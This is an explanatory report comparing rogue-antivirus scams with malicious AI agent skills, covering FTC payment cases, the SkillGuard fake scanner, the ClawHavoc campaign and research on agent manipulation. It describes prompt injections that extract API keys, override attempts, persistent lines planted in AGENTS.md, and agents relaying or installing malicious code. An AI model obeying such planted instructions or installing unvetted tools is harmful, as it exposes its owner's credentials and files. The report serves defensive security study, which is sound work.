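Police acted at almost the same time. Authorities in the United States and seven other countries seized computers and servers while investigating a group that had taken $72 million from buyers of fake antivirus. These raids may have caused some of the networks' payment trouble. Vrublevsky's arrest both removed a suspected seller and disrupted a payment processor. The figures can't separate the effect of arrests from that of losing card payments. McAfee's count also starts in late May, before the June arrests, so part of the fall may have had another cause.

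Taking down servers without disrupting payments seems to have been less effective. Hosting companies took down the central servers of AV1, AV2 and AV3, yet Stone-Gross and colleagues still saw new malware, installations and advertisements from all three in 2011. The sellers kept their infrastructure easy to replace. AV1, for example, had 276 domain names and 17 outer servers that only relayed traffic to the central one.

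Technical defenses probably helped, but it is hard to tell how much. CIO partly credited search engines, which had become better at filtering out manipulated results. Antivirus products may have contributed less, since the security company Zscaler found that 70% of them failed to detect fake antivirus. Detection counts are also an uncertain measure of the decline. Alfred Huger pointed out in a comment on Krebs' article that antivirus companies count only what their products already recognize, so a switch to new versions of fake antivirus could look like a drop. He still thought the decline was more likely real than not.

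Criminals' move to ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files or computer until they pay, is a plausible cause of fake antivirus's decline, but it is thinly documented. In *Is Fake AV on the Decline?*, Poremba reports that the security company ThreatTrack considered it a likely cause, and agrees, but gives no figures on how many criminals switched. The payment problems may also have prompted the move. Sellers who had lost their card accounts had good reason to switch, because ransomware operators can demand payment in forms that a bank can't reverse. Ransomware also doesn't depend on the victim believing a false alarm.

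Payment trouble and arrests together therefore best explain the sudden fall in 2011, but neither ended the trade for good. Wisniewski estimated that activity for the whole year was about half that of 2010, and said that when someone like Vrublevsky disappeared, someone else took over within a few months. Fake antivirus was still the most common scam he saw.

### Sellers who kept taking cards

Some later sellers operated openly as registered companies. The American retail chain Office Depot, for example, offered a free "PC Health Check" in its stores. The FTC alleged that the program first asked whether the computer was slow, crashed often, had received virus warnings or showed pop-up ads. If the customer answered yes to any question, the program reported signs of malware, whatever the scan found. Store staff then sold repairs that could cost hundreds of dollars.

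An employee complained to management in 2012 about "lying to a customer", but Office Depot kept using the program until late 2016. It stopped after a Seattle television station reported that the stores were finding malware on brand-new computers. In 2019 Office Depot agreed to pay $25 million, and its software supplier, Support.com, agreed to pay $10 million. The FTC sent refund checks to 541,247 people, averaging $63.35 each. Payment controls did not stop this version of the scam, perhaps because customers who bought a repair from a well-known shop had little reason to dispute the charge.

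Restoro and Reimage, the two Cypriot companies described at the beginning, produced many disputes but kept their card accounts. Their software was only the first sale. According to the FTC, buyers had to call a number to "activate" it, and the person who answered would connect to their computer, present routine error messages as signs of malware, and offer a technician's help for hundreds of dollars more.

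The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) against Nuvei, a Canadian payment company, describes how these sellers kept their accounts. Until 2025, Visa generally put a seller under monitoring if it had at least 100 disputes in a month and a dispute rate above about 1% of transactions. According to the complaint, Reimage's rate was above 1% in 57 of the 60 months from 2018 to 2022, and often between 4% and 9%. Nuvei allegedly spread Reimage's sales over several accounts to keep each below 100 disputes a month, and advised Reimage to refund unhappy customers before their complaints became chargebacks. AV3 had used the same tactic in 2009.

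In early 2020 Microsoft bought Reimage's software as a test, documented the whole scam and sent Visa the report. Visa fined Nuvei €25,000, which Nuvei deducted from Reimage's money. The complaint alleges that Nuvei then processed at least another $9.5 million in sales for Reimage, and stopped only when Reimage shut down after learning of the FTC's investigation in 2023. Nuvei agreed to pay $4.85 million and, according to Payments Dive, neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

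Another processor, Paddle, had settled similar charges for $5 million. The FTC (2025) barred it from serving technical support companies that use telemarketing or security pop-ups. Paddle said it hadn't processed payments for deceptive telemarketing and that the two companies had evaded its controls. Banks and card networks could have cut Reimage off years earlier, but doing so depended on processors that earned money from every sale.

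Card payments at least made refunds possible. In March 2025 the FTC offered $25.5 million through PayPal to 736,375 buyers of the Restoro and Reimage services. Only about $13.1 million reached them, and the FTC later mailed checks to those who hadn't accepted. After being deceived once, some may understandably have distrusted an unexpected email about money.

### Theft without a payment

A malicious skill that copies an AI agent's passwords or access keys works without the victim buying anything, so there is no payment for a processor to refuse or a bank to reverse. The victim also sees no unfamiliar charge on a card statement, and may learn of the theft only when someone uses the stolen password or key.

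Canceling a stolen key is probably the nearest equivalent to a chargeback. The company that issued the key can cancel it quickly, which stops the thief from using it again. But someone has to notice the theft first, and canceling the key doesn't recover files the thief has already copied or cryptocurrency that has left the victim's wallet.

A credential thief's income also depends less on persuasion. The thief can profit from any installation that reaches a valuable account, even if the account's owner would never have paid for anything. The thief also doesn't need the help desk and refund policy that AV1's owners needed to stay in business.

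## Have fake security tools already been aimed at AI agents?

At least one fake security tool has been aimed at AI agents, and it closely resembled rogue antivirus. SkillGuard, the supposed malware scanner described earlier, came from the ClawHub user c-goro. Snyk caught it in February 2026 while comparing popular community scanners.

### What SkillGuard did

SkillGuard's pretext of "updating definitions" was plausible because genuine scanners regularly download new lists of known threats. A user who noticed a download after installation would have had little reason to worry.

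Screenshots in Snyk's article show two other parts of the attack. One is a text file containing a prompt injection, formatted to look like system messages and meant to make the agent reveal API keys, the secret codes that give a program access to an online account. The other is a script meant to give the attacker remote control of the computer and send files containing credentials to an outside server. The injection was meant to fool the agent, but the keys and files belonged to its owner, so SkillGuard targeted both.

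The listing was gone from ClawHub by the time Snyk published its findings on February 11. It is unclear how many people SkillGuard affected. Snyk mentioned "the hundreds of users who installed it" but gave no source for the number. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* reports 7,743 downloads of another malicious skill, a fake copy of ClawHub's own installation tool. The download count doesn't show how many people or agents ran the skill, because someone can download a skill several times and never use it.

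Snyk's article also promotes the company's scanner, mcp-scan. That doesn't suggest Snyk invented the malware, and the screenshots are fairly specific. But the article doesn't include a copy of the skill or a file fingerprint, which other researchers would need to check the finding. The evidence that SkillGuard was malicious is reasonably good, though it comes from only one company, and the evidence about how far it spread is weak.

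It shouldn't be confused with several other tools that have nearly the same name. One is skill-guard, the wrapper around Snyk's scanner described earlier. Another is ClawHub's *SkillGuard Security Scanner*, which the registry's automated review marked as suspicious because the package contained no scanner. Its instructions were to download and run a program from npm, a registry of JavaScript code, and the package didn't document where that program came from. The review didn't find that the program was malicious, and it may be a good scanner.

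The listing in ClawHub's *Snyk Skill Scanner* (2026) also fetches its scanner from elsewhere, but the review rated it benign and advised users to verify the source first. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, cites a tool called SkillGuard as an example of a layered defense. It may well be a different SkillGuard, but someone who read the survey and then searched a registry for the name could easily have installed the wrong one.

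### ClawHavoc and its disguises

Ten days before Snyk's article, the security company Koi disclosed a much larger attack on the same registry. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) describes an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, of which 341 were malicious. Koi attributed 335 of them to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

Most of these skills contained little or no malware themselves. Each had a professional-looking description and a "Prerequisites" section claiming that the skill needed a helper program, which was actually the malware. The missing codec of 2008 worked in much the same way. People who use agents often have to install extra components, so one more didn't seem strange. On Macs the malware was usually Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It copies saved passwords, browser data, login keys for other computers and the contents of more than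 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

Koi sorted the skills by what they claimed to be, which few later studies have done. The table combines Koi's four categories of cryptocurrency and prediction-market tools into one.

| Disguise | Skills | Share of 341 |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency and prediction-market tools | 163 | 48% |
| YouTube tools | 57 | 17% |
| Finance and social media tools | 51 | 15% |
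| Misspelled copies of ClawHub's own tool | 29 | 9% |
| Automatic updaters | 28 | 8% |
| Google Workspace tools | 17 | 5% |

(Koi's categories add up to 345 rather than 341, so the shares are approximate.)

Three more skills included instructions for users to install a program called AuthTool, supposedly to handle authentication. With the 28 updaters, that makes 31 skills, about 9% of the total. Cryptocurrency lures were more than five times as common.

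Even 9% is a generous estimate of how many posed as protection. An updater doesn't necessarily claim to protect anything, although security experts advise people to keep their software up to date. The AuthTool skills posed as trading tools, and only the program they asked for had a security-related name. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) reports that boxed warnings throughout the skills' documentation described that program as a critical requirement. At least four skills in an early group of 30 used a download named after authentication. If a fake security tool has to present itself as protection, none of the categories in Koi's original audit clearly qualifies.

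Near-identical copies also make it hard to say how popular a disguise was. One uploader, hightower6eu, published 28 listings of a single updater design, with different random endings on the name. According to OpenSourceMalware, this uploader's updaters had a little over 500 downloads, out of almost 7,000 for all of the uploader's skills, while the copies of ClawHub's own tool had more than 3,000. Updaters therefore made up roughly the same small share of downloads as of listings.

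Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the skills disguised as updaters also set up a scheduled task, which kept the attacker's connection alive even after the owner removed the skill. The disguise was useful here because people expect an updater to run on its own at regular intervals, so the task might not look out of place.

Fake scanners do appear in Koi's later results. By February 16, ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had found 824 malicious ones, 483 more than before. They included about 25 new kinds of disguise, one of which was "fake security-scanning skills". Koi didn't say how many fake scanners there were. If all 483 additional skills had used new disguises, each new kind would have averaged about 19 skills, or 2% of the 824. The true average was lower because some of the additional skills used old disguises. Fake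 scanners could have been more common than average, but there is no sign that they were a large part of the campaign.

The timing suggests that publicity about malicious skills may have prompted the fake scanners. Koi's first report ended by recommending Clawdex, a skill that agents could install to check other skills against Koi's list of malicious ones. Within about two weeks, both SkillGuard and the fake scanners in Koi's update were discovered. Scammers had similarly exploited the Downadup worm by targeting people searching for a way to remove it. The publicity gave people a reason to want a scanner, but a few cases in one month can't show that it caused the fake ones.

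### Was the agent the victim, or its owner?

ClawHavoc used the agent mainly to reach its owner, but researchers disagree about who was supposed to follow the setup steps. *From Automation to Infection* (2026), by Google's malware-checking service VirusTotal, describes instructions for users to download and run a program. *ClawHavoc*, an analysis by the Chinese security company Antiy CERT, compares the campaign to ClickFix, in which people install malware by hand. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) instead describes an agent that reads the same kind of instructions as a normal part of its task and carries them out.

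Both accounts are plausible, because people and agents read the same SKILL.md file. The Mac instructions that Koi reproduced seem written for a person, since the steps were to visit a web page, copy a script and paste it into a terminal. But an agent with permission to run commands could follow the same steps without a person seeing the request, and the passwords and wallets would still be the owner's.

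Some skills were designed to change the agent itself. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, tested suspicious skills from two other registries and confirmed 157 as malicious. One of these, AI Truthfulness Enforcer, posed as a safety tool, and its name might appeal to someone who worries that their agent makes things up. Its text contained a "MANDATORY ACTIVATION PROTOCOL", described the skill as "unbypassable" and included five separate attempts to override the agent's other instructions.

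This skill is probably the clearest example of a fake safety tool aimed at the agent's behavior, but it is less like antivirus than SkillGuard was, because it supposedly protected against the agent's own errors rather than malware. Liu and colleagues describe how the skill tried to take control, but not what its author hoped to gain. They classed it with 16 skills that tried to control the agent and mostly didn't steal data.

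Guo and colleagues found even fewer attacks of this type. Of the 703 malicious ClawHub skills they collected, only 12 targeted the agent's goals, identity or order of priorities, and most of the rest delivered ordinary malware. One skill, project-init, added a command to the agent's settings so that every new session downloaded and ran the attacker's code, even if the owner never used the skill again. It didn't pose as a security tool, but an attacker could easily justify the same change in a fake one, since people expect protection to start whenever the agent does.

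The hijacked release of Trivy, by contrast, would have affected a developer whether or not an AI agent was involved, because it stole keys from automated software builds.

### Why the counts of malicious skills differ

Published counts of malicious skills range from dozens to more than a thousand, even for ClawHub in the same few weeks, partly because some researchers included skills that had already been removed. Antiy CERT searched ClawHub's historical repository and found 1,184 malicious packages up to February 5. Two accounts had uploaded 1,067 of them. Koi's audit four days earlier covered only the skills then on the registry, and hightower6eu and others kept uploading afterward.

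Researchers also used different definitions of malicious. *ClawdPwned* assessed 2,556 ClawHub skills against a standard list of security risks for language models and judged 49 likely to be malicious. Guo and colleagues cite a Snyk study that confirmed 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills. Unit 42 cites a much higher estimate from Bitdefender, that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analyzed in the first weeks carried malicious payloads.

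Larger studies of several registries found much lower rates. *MalSkills* (2026) describes a detection system that flagged 620 of about 150,000 skills from seven registries. The researchers confirmed 400 as malicious after reading them.

| Study | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, February 1 | 2,857 on ClawHub | 341 | 11.9% |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 on ClawHub | 49 | 1.9% |
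| Koi, February 16 | more than 10,700 on ClawHub | 824 | about 7.7% |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 on two other registries | 157 | 0.16% |
| *MalSkills* | about 150,000 on seven registries | 400 | about 0.27% |

ClawHub's early figures are so high mainly because a few people uploaded hundreds of skills to a small registry. In Guo and colleagues' collection, two accounts uploaded 81% of the malicious skills. Liu and colleagues found a similar concentration elsewhere, with one publisher behind 85 of their 157 cases. A single uploader can therefore make a disguise look common. For example, hightower6eu copied an updater 28 times. If that account had copied a fake scanner instead, security disguises would have looked like an established trend.

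### Cases since the spring

Reports from later in 2026 describe many malicious skills but few that posed as security tools. Between February and May, Unit 42 found five harmful skills that ClawHub hadn't blocked. Two claimed to help users of TradingView, a charting service for traders, but installed password-stealing malware. Another claimed to connect the agent to services such as Reddit and Spotify.

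The other two made money through the agent's actions. One was presented as offering financial advice but made the agent recommend products through links that earned its publisher a commission. The second had agents pool cryptocurrency for a token launch in which its operator could buy first at the lowest price. The agents' owners or outside buyers stood to lose money. None of the five was a fake security tool. Palo Alto Networks sells Koi's product, so Unit 42's findings and Koi's aren't fully independent.

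In August, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that attackers had cloned existing skills and later added code to steal credentials from the agents' owners. The security company Zenity Labs found one family of such skills with 1.7 million downloads. Because a cloned skill looks like the original, attackers could also copy a trusted security scanner and add malicious code later.

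VirusTotal returned to the subject in October with *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), part of a series for which it analyzed 35,878 skills. Such hidden instructions target both the agent, which has to read and follow them, and the reviewer, who has to miss them. The owner may still suffer the resulting theft or damage.

In November, *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported a count by the security company Acronis. The skills posed as "utilities" and installed malware that stole information, controlled the computer or mined cryptocurrency. "Utilities" could include both security scanners and updaters, so it is unclear how many of the skills claimed to offer protection.

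Criminals who target the owners of agents directly also seem to favor other disguises. In Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware*, 30 of 38 cases involved imitation AI software, and 26 used the Claude brand. Many victims had searched for an AI coding tool and landed on a fake installation page. An attacker who wants access to a developer's computer can therefore imitate a tool the developer is already looking for. The cases were selected because they involved AI brands, so they don't show how common such fakes are among all malware.

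### Are security disguises common?

Published evidence suggests that fake security tools are a small minority of known malicious skills, perhaps a few percent. SkillGuard and the fake scanners Koi found clearly qualify, AI Truthfulness Enforcer qualifies if guarding against an agent's own errors counts as protection, and the updaters are borderline. Koi's original audit is the best evidence that fake scanners were rare at first. It covered the whole registry and sorted skills by disguise, so a large group of fake scanners would have been hard to miss.

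Attackers may also have reason to prefer other disguises. A malicious skill usually gets the agent's permissions however it is presented, so an attacker who wants cryptocurrency wallets may do better with a trading tool, because the people who install one are likely to own cryptocurrency.

Later reporting could easily miss a rise in security disguises, though, because most researchers sort malicious skills by what they do. Guo and colleagues' 15 categories include stealing credentials and installing malware, but none describes a skill's disguise. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) groups 82 hidden malicious skills by the attacker's goal, such as credential theft or disabling safety controls. Either study would count a fake scanner that steals passwords as credential theft, alongside fake calendars and trading bots that do the same. Antiy CERT does sort by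 disguise, but it puts updaters and a "mac-optimizer" together under system utilities. The optimizer sounds like the PC repair programs that Restoro sold, but its name alone doesn't show whether it was presented as protection.

The totals are also too low. *MalSkills* found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills on three registries that ran or claimed to run security checks. According to *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026), the security company AIR built a harmless test skill that passed several scanners and, by AIR's count, reached 26,000 agents. A malicious skill might spread as widely before anyone reported it. Liu and colleagues call their 157 cases a lower bound, partly because they ran each skill for only 60 seconds. They also left out MCP servers, so a fake scanner offered as one wouldn't have appeared in their results.

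Reviewers also encounter legitimate security tools that look malicious, as Skill Defender did. In Liu and colleagues' tests, 762 skills did something that warranted a closer look, and reviewers didn't confirm 605 of them as malicious. Most of the 605 were harmless tools with security-related functions, such as password managers and programs for testing a system's defenses. A fake tool that did nothing malicious during the test could have gone undetected among them.

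The biggest gap in these studies is that they looked for malicious behavior, such as stealing files or overriding the agent's instructions, so they could miss fake security tools that do nothing. A skill might claim to scan for malware but check nothing and always report a clean result, which could lead its user to install dangerous skills. To find such skills, researchers would have to test every advertised scanner on known malware. Snyk tested Skill Defender this way, and it rated Snyk's malicious test skill "CLEAN".

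## How does an agent come to choose, install and obey a fake security tool?

Suppose a developer has read about malicious skills and asks an agent to find and install a scanner that checks other skills for malware. For an attack using a fake scanner to succeed, the agent has to find the scanner, choose it over the alternatives, install it and load its instructions. If the scanner also changes the agent's memory or settings, those changes can keep affecting the agent after the developer deletes the scanner.

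| Stage | What the agent sees | What it can check | What the attacker controls | Closest step in rogue antivirus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Search results, registry listings, documentation | Whether the listing exists and which account published it | Name, description, copies on other sites | Manipulated search results and ads |
| Selection | Descriptions, rankings, download counts | Little, unless it opens the files | The wording and, to some extent, the counts | The fake scan that made people want the product |
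| Installation | Setup instructions and files | The files, before running them | Both | The user's own download |
| Loading | SKILL.md and the output of scripts | Whether the instructions fit the description | Both | The list of invented threats, but with no power to direct other software |
| Continued presence | Its own memory and settings | Whether they have changed, if an earlier copy exists | Anything the skill wrote there | Restored startup entries and deleted restore points |

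Unlike the path of rogue antivirus, this one has no payment step, because the attacker can profit from stolen keys.

### Discovery

An agent looking for a scanner reads search results, registry listings and project pages, and attackers can put text in all of them. FakeGit, a malware campaign on the code-hosting site GitHub, did this with about 7,600 malicious repositories (public project folders), according to Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026). More than 800 of them posed as skills or MCP servers. The operators copied established projects and developers' profiles, sometimes changing a single character in a name. The repositories' setup instructions sent visitors to a ZIP file containing malware, which installed a password stealer.

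At least one of the fakes, agent-audit, posed as a security tool, and another was named mcp-for-security. But nearly two-thirds of the fake MCP servers posed as connectors for cloud services, databases and other programs, so fake security tools were again probably a minority. Island, which sells security products, measured more than 14 million downloads from about 200 of the repositories. That figure covers the whole campaign, not just the AI-themed part, and counts downloads rather than infected computers.

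Island also found more than 600 listings for the fake skills and servers on public registries, including LobeHub and Glama. Some registries had copied the attackers' setup instructions, so an agent that finds the same scanner on GitHub and on two registries may be reading the same attacker's text in all three places.

Attackers can also raise a skill's position in a registry's search results. Saha and colleagues added a short string of words to SKILL.md files, chosen to match search terms such as "email" or "tax", and ranked each altered skill against the 20 leading skills in its category. The altered skill reached the top three in 56% of cases and the top ten in 80%, where random placement would give roughly 14% and 48%. Those results are for text tuned on the same search model used in the test. Text tuned on other models reached the top three in 14% to 24% of cases and the top ten in about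 50% to 62%, depending on the model and method. In a simulation of ClawHub's ranking, which also counts downloads, the altered skills beat the baseline in 74% of cases.

### Names that nobody has registered

Agents sometimes recommend skills that don't exist, which gives an attacker the chance to create them. *Skills That Don't Exist* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) put 15,000 questions to 12 models and agents and searched registries and GitHub for every skill they recommended. Depending on the system, between 6.5% and 62.0% of the distinct names matched no skill. Many of these names described a function, such as "file-system-operations", and a request for a malware scanner could plausibly produce a similar phrase. Letting the systems search the web didn't solve the problem, because the results showed that a phrase was meaningful but not that anyone had published a skill under that name.

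Some models invent the same name repeatedly. When asked the same question ten times, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave its most common invented name 7.8 times on average. In that experiment, which used only 500 questions, 50 names covered 96% of the model's invented recommendations. It invented 2,982 names over the full set of 15,000 questions, so an attacker would probably need far more than 50 names to catch most users.

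The invention rates may also overstate how often agents invent names in everyday use. Many of the questions came from forum posts that asked for any suitable tool, and "visual-studio-code", which counted as an invented skill, may have been a sensible answer to the original post. Agents also differed in how often they recommended anything. Claude Code recommended nothing for 91% of the questions and invented only 81 names.

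Even so, the attack is easy to try. ClawHub accepts uploads from accounts that are a week old, and the registry SkillsMP automatically indexes public repositories, so neither depends on human review before publication. Once an attacker has registered an invented name, a check that the skill exists will succeed. According to Unit 42's *Phantom Squatting*, attackers already register web addresses that language models invent for real brands.

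Documentation can also lead an agent to a software package or web domain that nobody has registered. Some websites publish a file called llms.txt to help AI systems use the site. Schneier's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) describes an Israeli startup's study of 8,265 of these files (including a longer version that some sites publish) from defense contractors and other large companies. Files on 120 sites pointed to unregistered packages or domains. Ars Technica's *Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed unowned code inside corporate networks* (2026) reports 227 affected install commands. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists possible causes, including renamed packages, copying errors and documentation that an AI had made up.

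The researchers registered a handful of the names and published packages that contacted their server when run. A signal arrived from a Fortune 500 company within an hour, and a few dozen more followed from other companies. According to the records, coding agents, including Claude, Codex and Hermes, were involved in the installations.

An agent that checks where such an instruction came from will find the real company's website. If a security company's documentation named a scanner whose name nobody had registered, an attacker could register it and wouldn't have to compete with other scanners. However, most llms.txt files seem to have few readers. Common Crawl, which archives web pages, cites a study by the search-analytics company Ahrefs in which 97% of the files received no requests.

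### Selection

If the search turns up several scanners, the agent has to choose one. Saha and colleagues tested how much a description can influence that choice. They took 100 real ClawHub skills for email, travel, tax, health and writing prompts, and made four variants of each by adding one sentence to the description. An agent with a suitable task then chose between the original and a variant that worked identically. With five tasks for each pair, this gave 2,000 choices for each of four models. The agents picked the variant 77.6% of the time, against an expected 50% if the added sentence made no difference.

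The added sentences boasted that the skill was "the most advanced", ordered the agent to choose it, claimed that its author updated it regularly, or claimed that it was secure. The security claims included "This skill is very secured and trustworthy" and "This skill is trusted by cybersecurity teams", but none of the published examples used the word "verified". Boasts and orders shifted the agents' choices the most. Security claims also shifted them, but by less.

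The wording may not explain the whole effect. In the published examples, the variants also have "-pro" added to their names, which could make them more attractive. The researchers didn't report a comparison with a neutral extra sentence, so some of the preference could be for longer descriptions. The skills also weren't security tools. "Trusted by cybersecurity teams" is an odd claim for a tax skill but an ordinary one for a scanner, so it might work better or worse there.

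Popularity is hardly a safer guide than the description. Li and colleagues cite the security company Mitiga, which observed automated accounts downloading malicious skills in bulk and leaving positive reviews. During ClawHavoc, one skill reached the top of its category before anyone discovered it was malicious.

Sellers of rogue antivirus had to create demand for it, usually with a fake scan. When an agent is already choosing from a list of scanners, the attacker only has to make the fake one look slightly better than the others, some of which may be good.

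### Installation

Saha and colleagues paired only harmless skills, so their experiment didn't test whether an agent would notice a dangerous one. Island came closer to testing this when it asked Claude Code to find a free skill for writing film-style prompts and explain how to install it. Claude Code opened two matching repositories, one legitimate and one from FakeGit, and recommended the legitimate one. But it also offered the malicious one as an alternative and repeated the attackers' setup steps, which included clicking past a Windows security warning.

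In other runs, Claude Code looked more closely at the malicious repository and refused to recommend it. Island didn't say how many runs it did, so the test shows that the mistake can happen but not how often. When Island asked Gemini and ChatGPT for a free server to connect an agent to Walmart, Gemini put a malicious repository first, and ChatGPT called the same one the best place to start.

In all of these tests the agent only passed on instructions, and a person would have had to carry them out, much as victims of rogue antivirus downloaded the program themselves. Yuan and colleagues got an agent to do the installation itself. They published a harmless skill under a name that Claude Code reliably invented, then asked it the question that had produced the name. Claude Code recommended the skill and, when told to install it, found it on GitHub and installed it. This was a single case, with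 a name chosen because it was likely to work, but the signals from the llms.txt packages show that agents on real company networks also install software nobody has vetted.

An agent could sometimes spot a fake tool by opening its files. A FakeGit repository that claimed to offer 263 tools for the data service Databricks led to a ZIP with only three files: a launcher, a renamed program for running code, and malware disguised as a text file. A real MCP server would have contained source code and setup information. A fake scanner made up only of written instructions would give the agent much less evidence that it was fake.

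Getting an agent to install a malicious skill may also be one of the harder attacks to carry out without the user's help. In *AutoRedClaw*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) placed malicious text in the emails, web pages and files that agents read while doing ordinary tasks. Some of the text was meant to make the agent install a malicious skill, and some to make it alter its own memory or instruction files. Skill installation had the lowest attack success rate (the share of runs in which the agent completes the harmful action) in almost all the agent programs tested. The researchers think this is because the agent has to find the package, sometimes download it, and put it in the right folder. A developer who asks for a scanner has already told the agent to do all of that, so the agent is probably more likely to install a fake one.

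### Loading

The fake scanner's name and description are in the system prompt from the start of every session, so they can affect the agent even if it never uses the skill. Li and colleagues point out that they are therefore more important for a reviewer to check than the skill's instructions.

Skills are meant to give the agent instructions, so the agent can recognize a malicious instruction only if it knows what the skill should and shouldn't do. Li and colleagues argue that the skill's description is too vague to establish this. An instruction to read every file in a private folder would be strange in a calendar skill, but it could be exactly what the user wants from a scanner. ClawSafety, a set of 120 test cases, gives more direct evidence of how much this matters because it plants malicious instructions in skill files as well as in emails and web pages.

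If the fake scanner's script prints "no threats found" without checking anything, the agent may take this for the result of a real scan, because it normally sees only the output. The animated scans of 2009 fooled people for much the same reason. But rogue antivirus depended on its victims to act on its repeated warnings, whereas a loaded skill can direct an agent that already has access to the developer's files.

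*MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) contrasts malicious tools with traditional malware, which often breaks into a computer through a software flaw. A malicious tool runs because the agent chose it for a task. In this respect it is closer to rogue antivirus, whose makers also preferred to have the victim's cooperation. Hu and colleagues add that a tool doesn't usually receive the user's request or the record of the agent's actions unless the agent passes them on. But it can read the agent's memory and the user's passwords and keys if they are stored on the disk, as they often are.

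### What remains after removal

At the start of each session, agents read some of their instructions from files such as AGENTS.md or, for Claude Code, CLAUDE.md. A skill that can write to the disk can add a line to one of these files. Li and colleagues note that the agent can't tell such a line from one that the user wrote, and that the line stays after the user removes the skill. The rogue antivirus of 2008 also resisted removal, but it had to keep a program running to restore its startup entries, whereas the added line needs no program of its own because the agent reads it and acts on it.

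*AutoRedClaw* tested whether agents obey malicious instructions planted before they are given an ordinary task. Attacks succeeded most often when the instructions were in AGENTS.md, with an average success rate of 50.9% across five agent programs and 77.8% on OpenClaw. Separate tests measured whether outside text could make an agent alter its own files. Among the text files, SOUL.md, which describes the agent's personality and limits, was the easiest to change, with an average success rate of 42.7%.

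These rates are higher than a random set of attacks would produce, because the researchers kept only attacks that had already worked at least once on OpenClaw with the model DeepSeek V4 Pro. That was about 20% of the attempts to plant instructions and 46% of the attempts to exploit them. The averages by file exclude that model but still include OpenClaw. The models tested are also no longer the newest. The comparison between files is probably more reliable than the individual percentages.

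Settings files can be just as useful to an attacker. Li and colleagues describe two flaws that the security company Check Point found in Claude Code. One let a malicious project run commands as the agent started, before the user was asked whether to trust the project. The other let a project send the agent's traffic, including its access tokens, to a server the attacker chose. Such changes to an agent's settings affect everything it does afterward, not just tasks that involve the skill.

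Removing a fake scanner from its registry doesn't uninstall it from people's computers. In July 2026, after Zenity Labs reported a malicious campaign, the hosting platforms took down the campaign's listings and repositories within twelve hours. Copies remained on other sites and on users' machines, and the attackers had stored the same installation file in seven places. The skill format has no way to send a withdrawal notice to installed copies when a registry removes the original.

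### What the security label adds

A fake calendar skill could go through the same five stages, because none of them requires the skill to pose as a security tool. Posing as one mainly gives the attacker an excuse for what the skill does once it is installed.

Broad access is the clearest example of something a security tool can have without arousing suspicion. Cato CTRL built a demonstration skill that was presented as a GIF converter but downloaded and ran ransomware. Someone watching it closely might have wondered why a GIF converter was opening files all over the disk. A security scanner is expected to do that, and it could even read passwords and keys without seeming odd, since finding exposed ones is a normal security task.

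Genuine scanners can look malicious, as Skill Defender did, so a request to exclude a fake scanner's folder from other checks also sounds reasonable. If the agent agrees, other scanners may never examine that folder.

An attacker can just as easily explain frequent updates, as SkillGuard's supposed "definitions" showed. Li and colleagues cite a survey of 142,836 published skills in which 17,822, about one in eight, referred to untrusted outside sources of instructions. An agent that refused every such skill would lose many harmless ones, and a real scanner needs updates to catch new threats. The attacker can therefore publish a clean version and later change what the tool downloads.

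Even a permanent change to AGENTS.md can look responsible. A careful developer might add a rule that the agent must check every new skill with a particular scanner. If that scanner is fake, the rule would let the attacker decide what else the agent installs.

It is unclear how much the label helps in practice. Saha and colleagues measured whether security claims made an agent more likely to choose a skill, but not whether the agent then let that skill do more.

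## Are agents told to secure themselves more exposed?

An agent told to find and install protection is probably more exposed than one with an ordinary task, mainly because it goes looking for new software. It is less clear whether looking for a security tool is riskier than looking for any other tool. An agent that only checks its settings may end up safer. No published study seems to have tested this directly, so the evidence comes from experiments on related questions.

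### Security instructions written for agents

SlowMist, a blockchain security company, publishes *openclaw-security-practice-guide*, which it wrote for the OpenClaw agent to follow in hardening its own setup (leaving attackers fewer ways in). The owner pastes the guide into a chat, asks the agent to look for conflicts with the current setup, and then tells it to go ahead. The agent tightens file permissions, adopts rules about which commands need the owner's approval, and schedules a nightly security check. SlowMist designed the guide for computers where OpenClaw has full administrator rights and keeps installing new skills.

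SlowMist acknowledges that a weak model may misread the rules or lock the wrong file, and that a malicious skill could use prompt injection to make the agent act as though the rules had changed. The script for the nightly check runs with administrator rights, so anyone who altered it could run their own code with those rights every night. The newer version of the guide therefore has the agent lock the script against changes.

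A fake guide could work the same way as SlowMist's, with the owner telling the agent to follow it. Nothing suggests that SlowMist's guide is malicious. Remote OpenClaw's *OpenClaw Security Hardening* already repackages that guide for its readers. Its installation command fetches the files from SlowMist's repository, but someone who copied the page could change the address. Owners can also ask their agents to install one of the many scanners offered as skills, and SlowMist offers a security skill alongside its guide.

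### What "secure yourself" can mean

An owner who wants a safer agent might ask it to check its settings, find and install protection, or respond to an alarm.

Checking settings means reading the agent's configuration and permissions and reporting or fixing what looks wrong. It doesn't have to involve new software, especially if the agent program has its own audit command. The agent can still do damage by changing the wrong setting, but there is no obvious point at which it would install a fake security tool.

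Finding and installing protection sends the agent to search engines and registries, where it has to judge tools made by strangers.

An attacker who fakes a security warning can invent the problem and supply the remedy, as the sellers of rogue antivirus did. An agent that responds to the warning may not need to search for a remedy at all.

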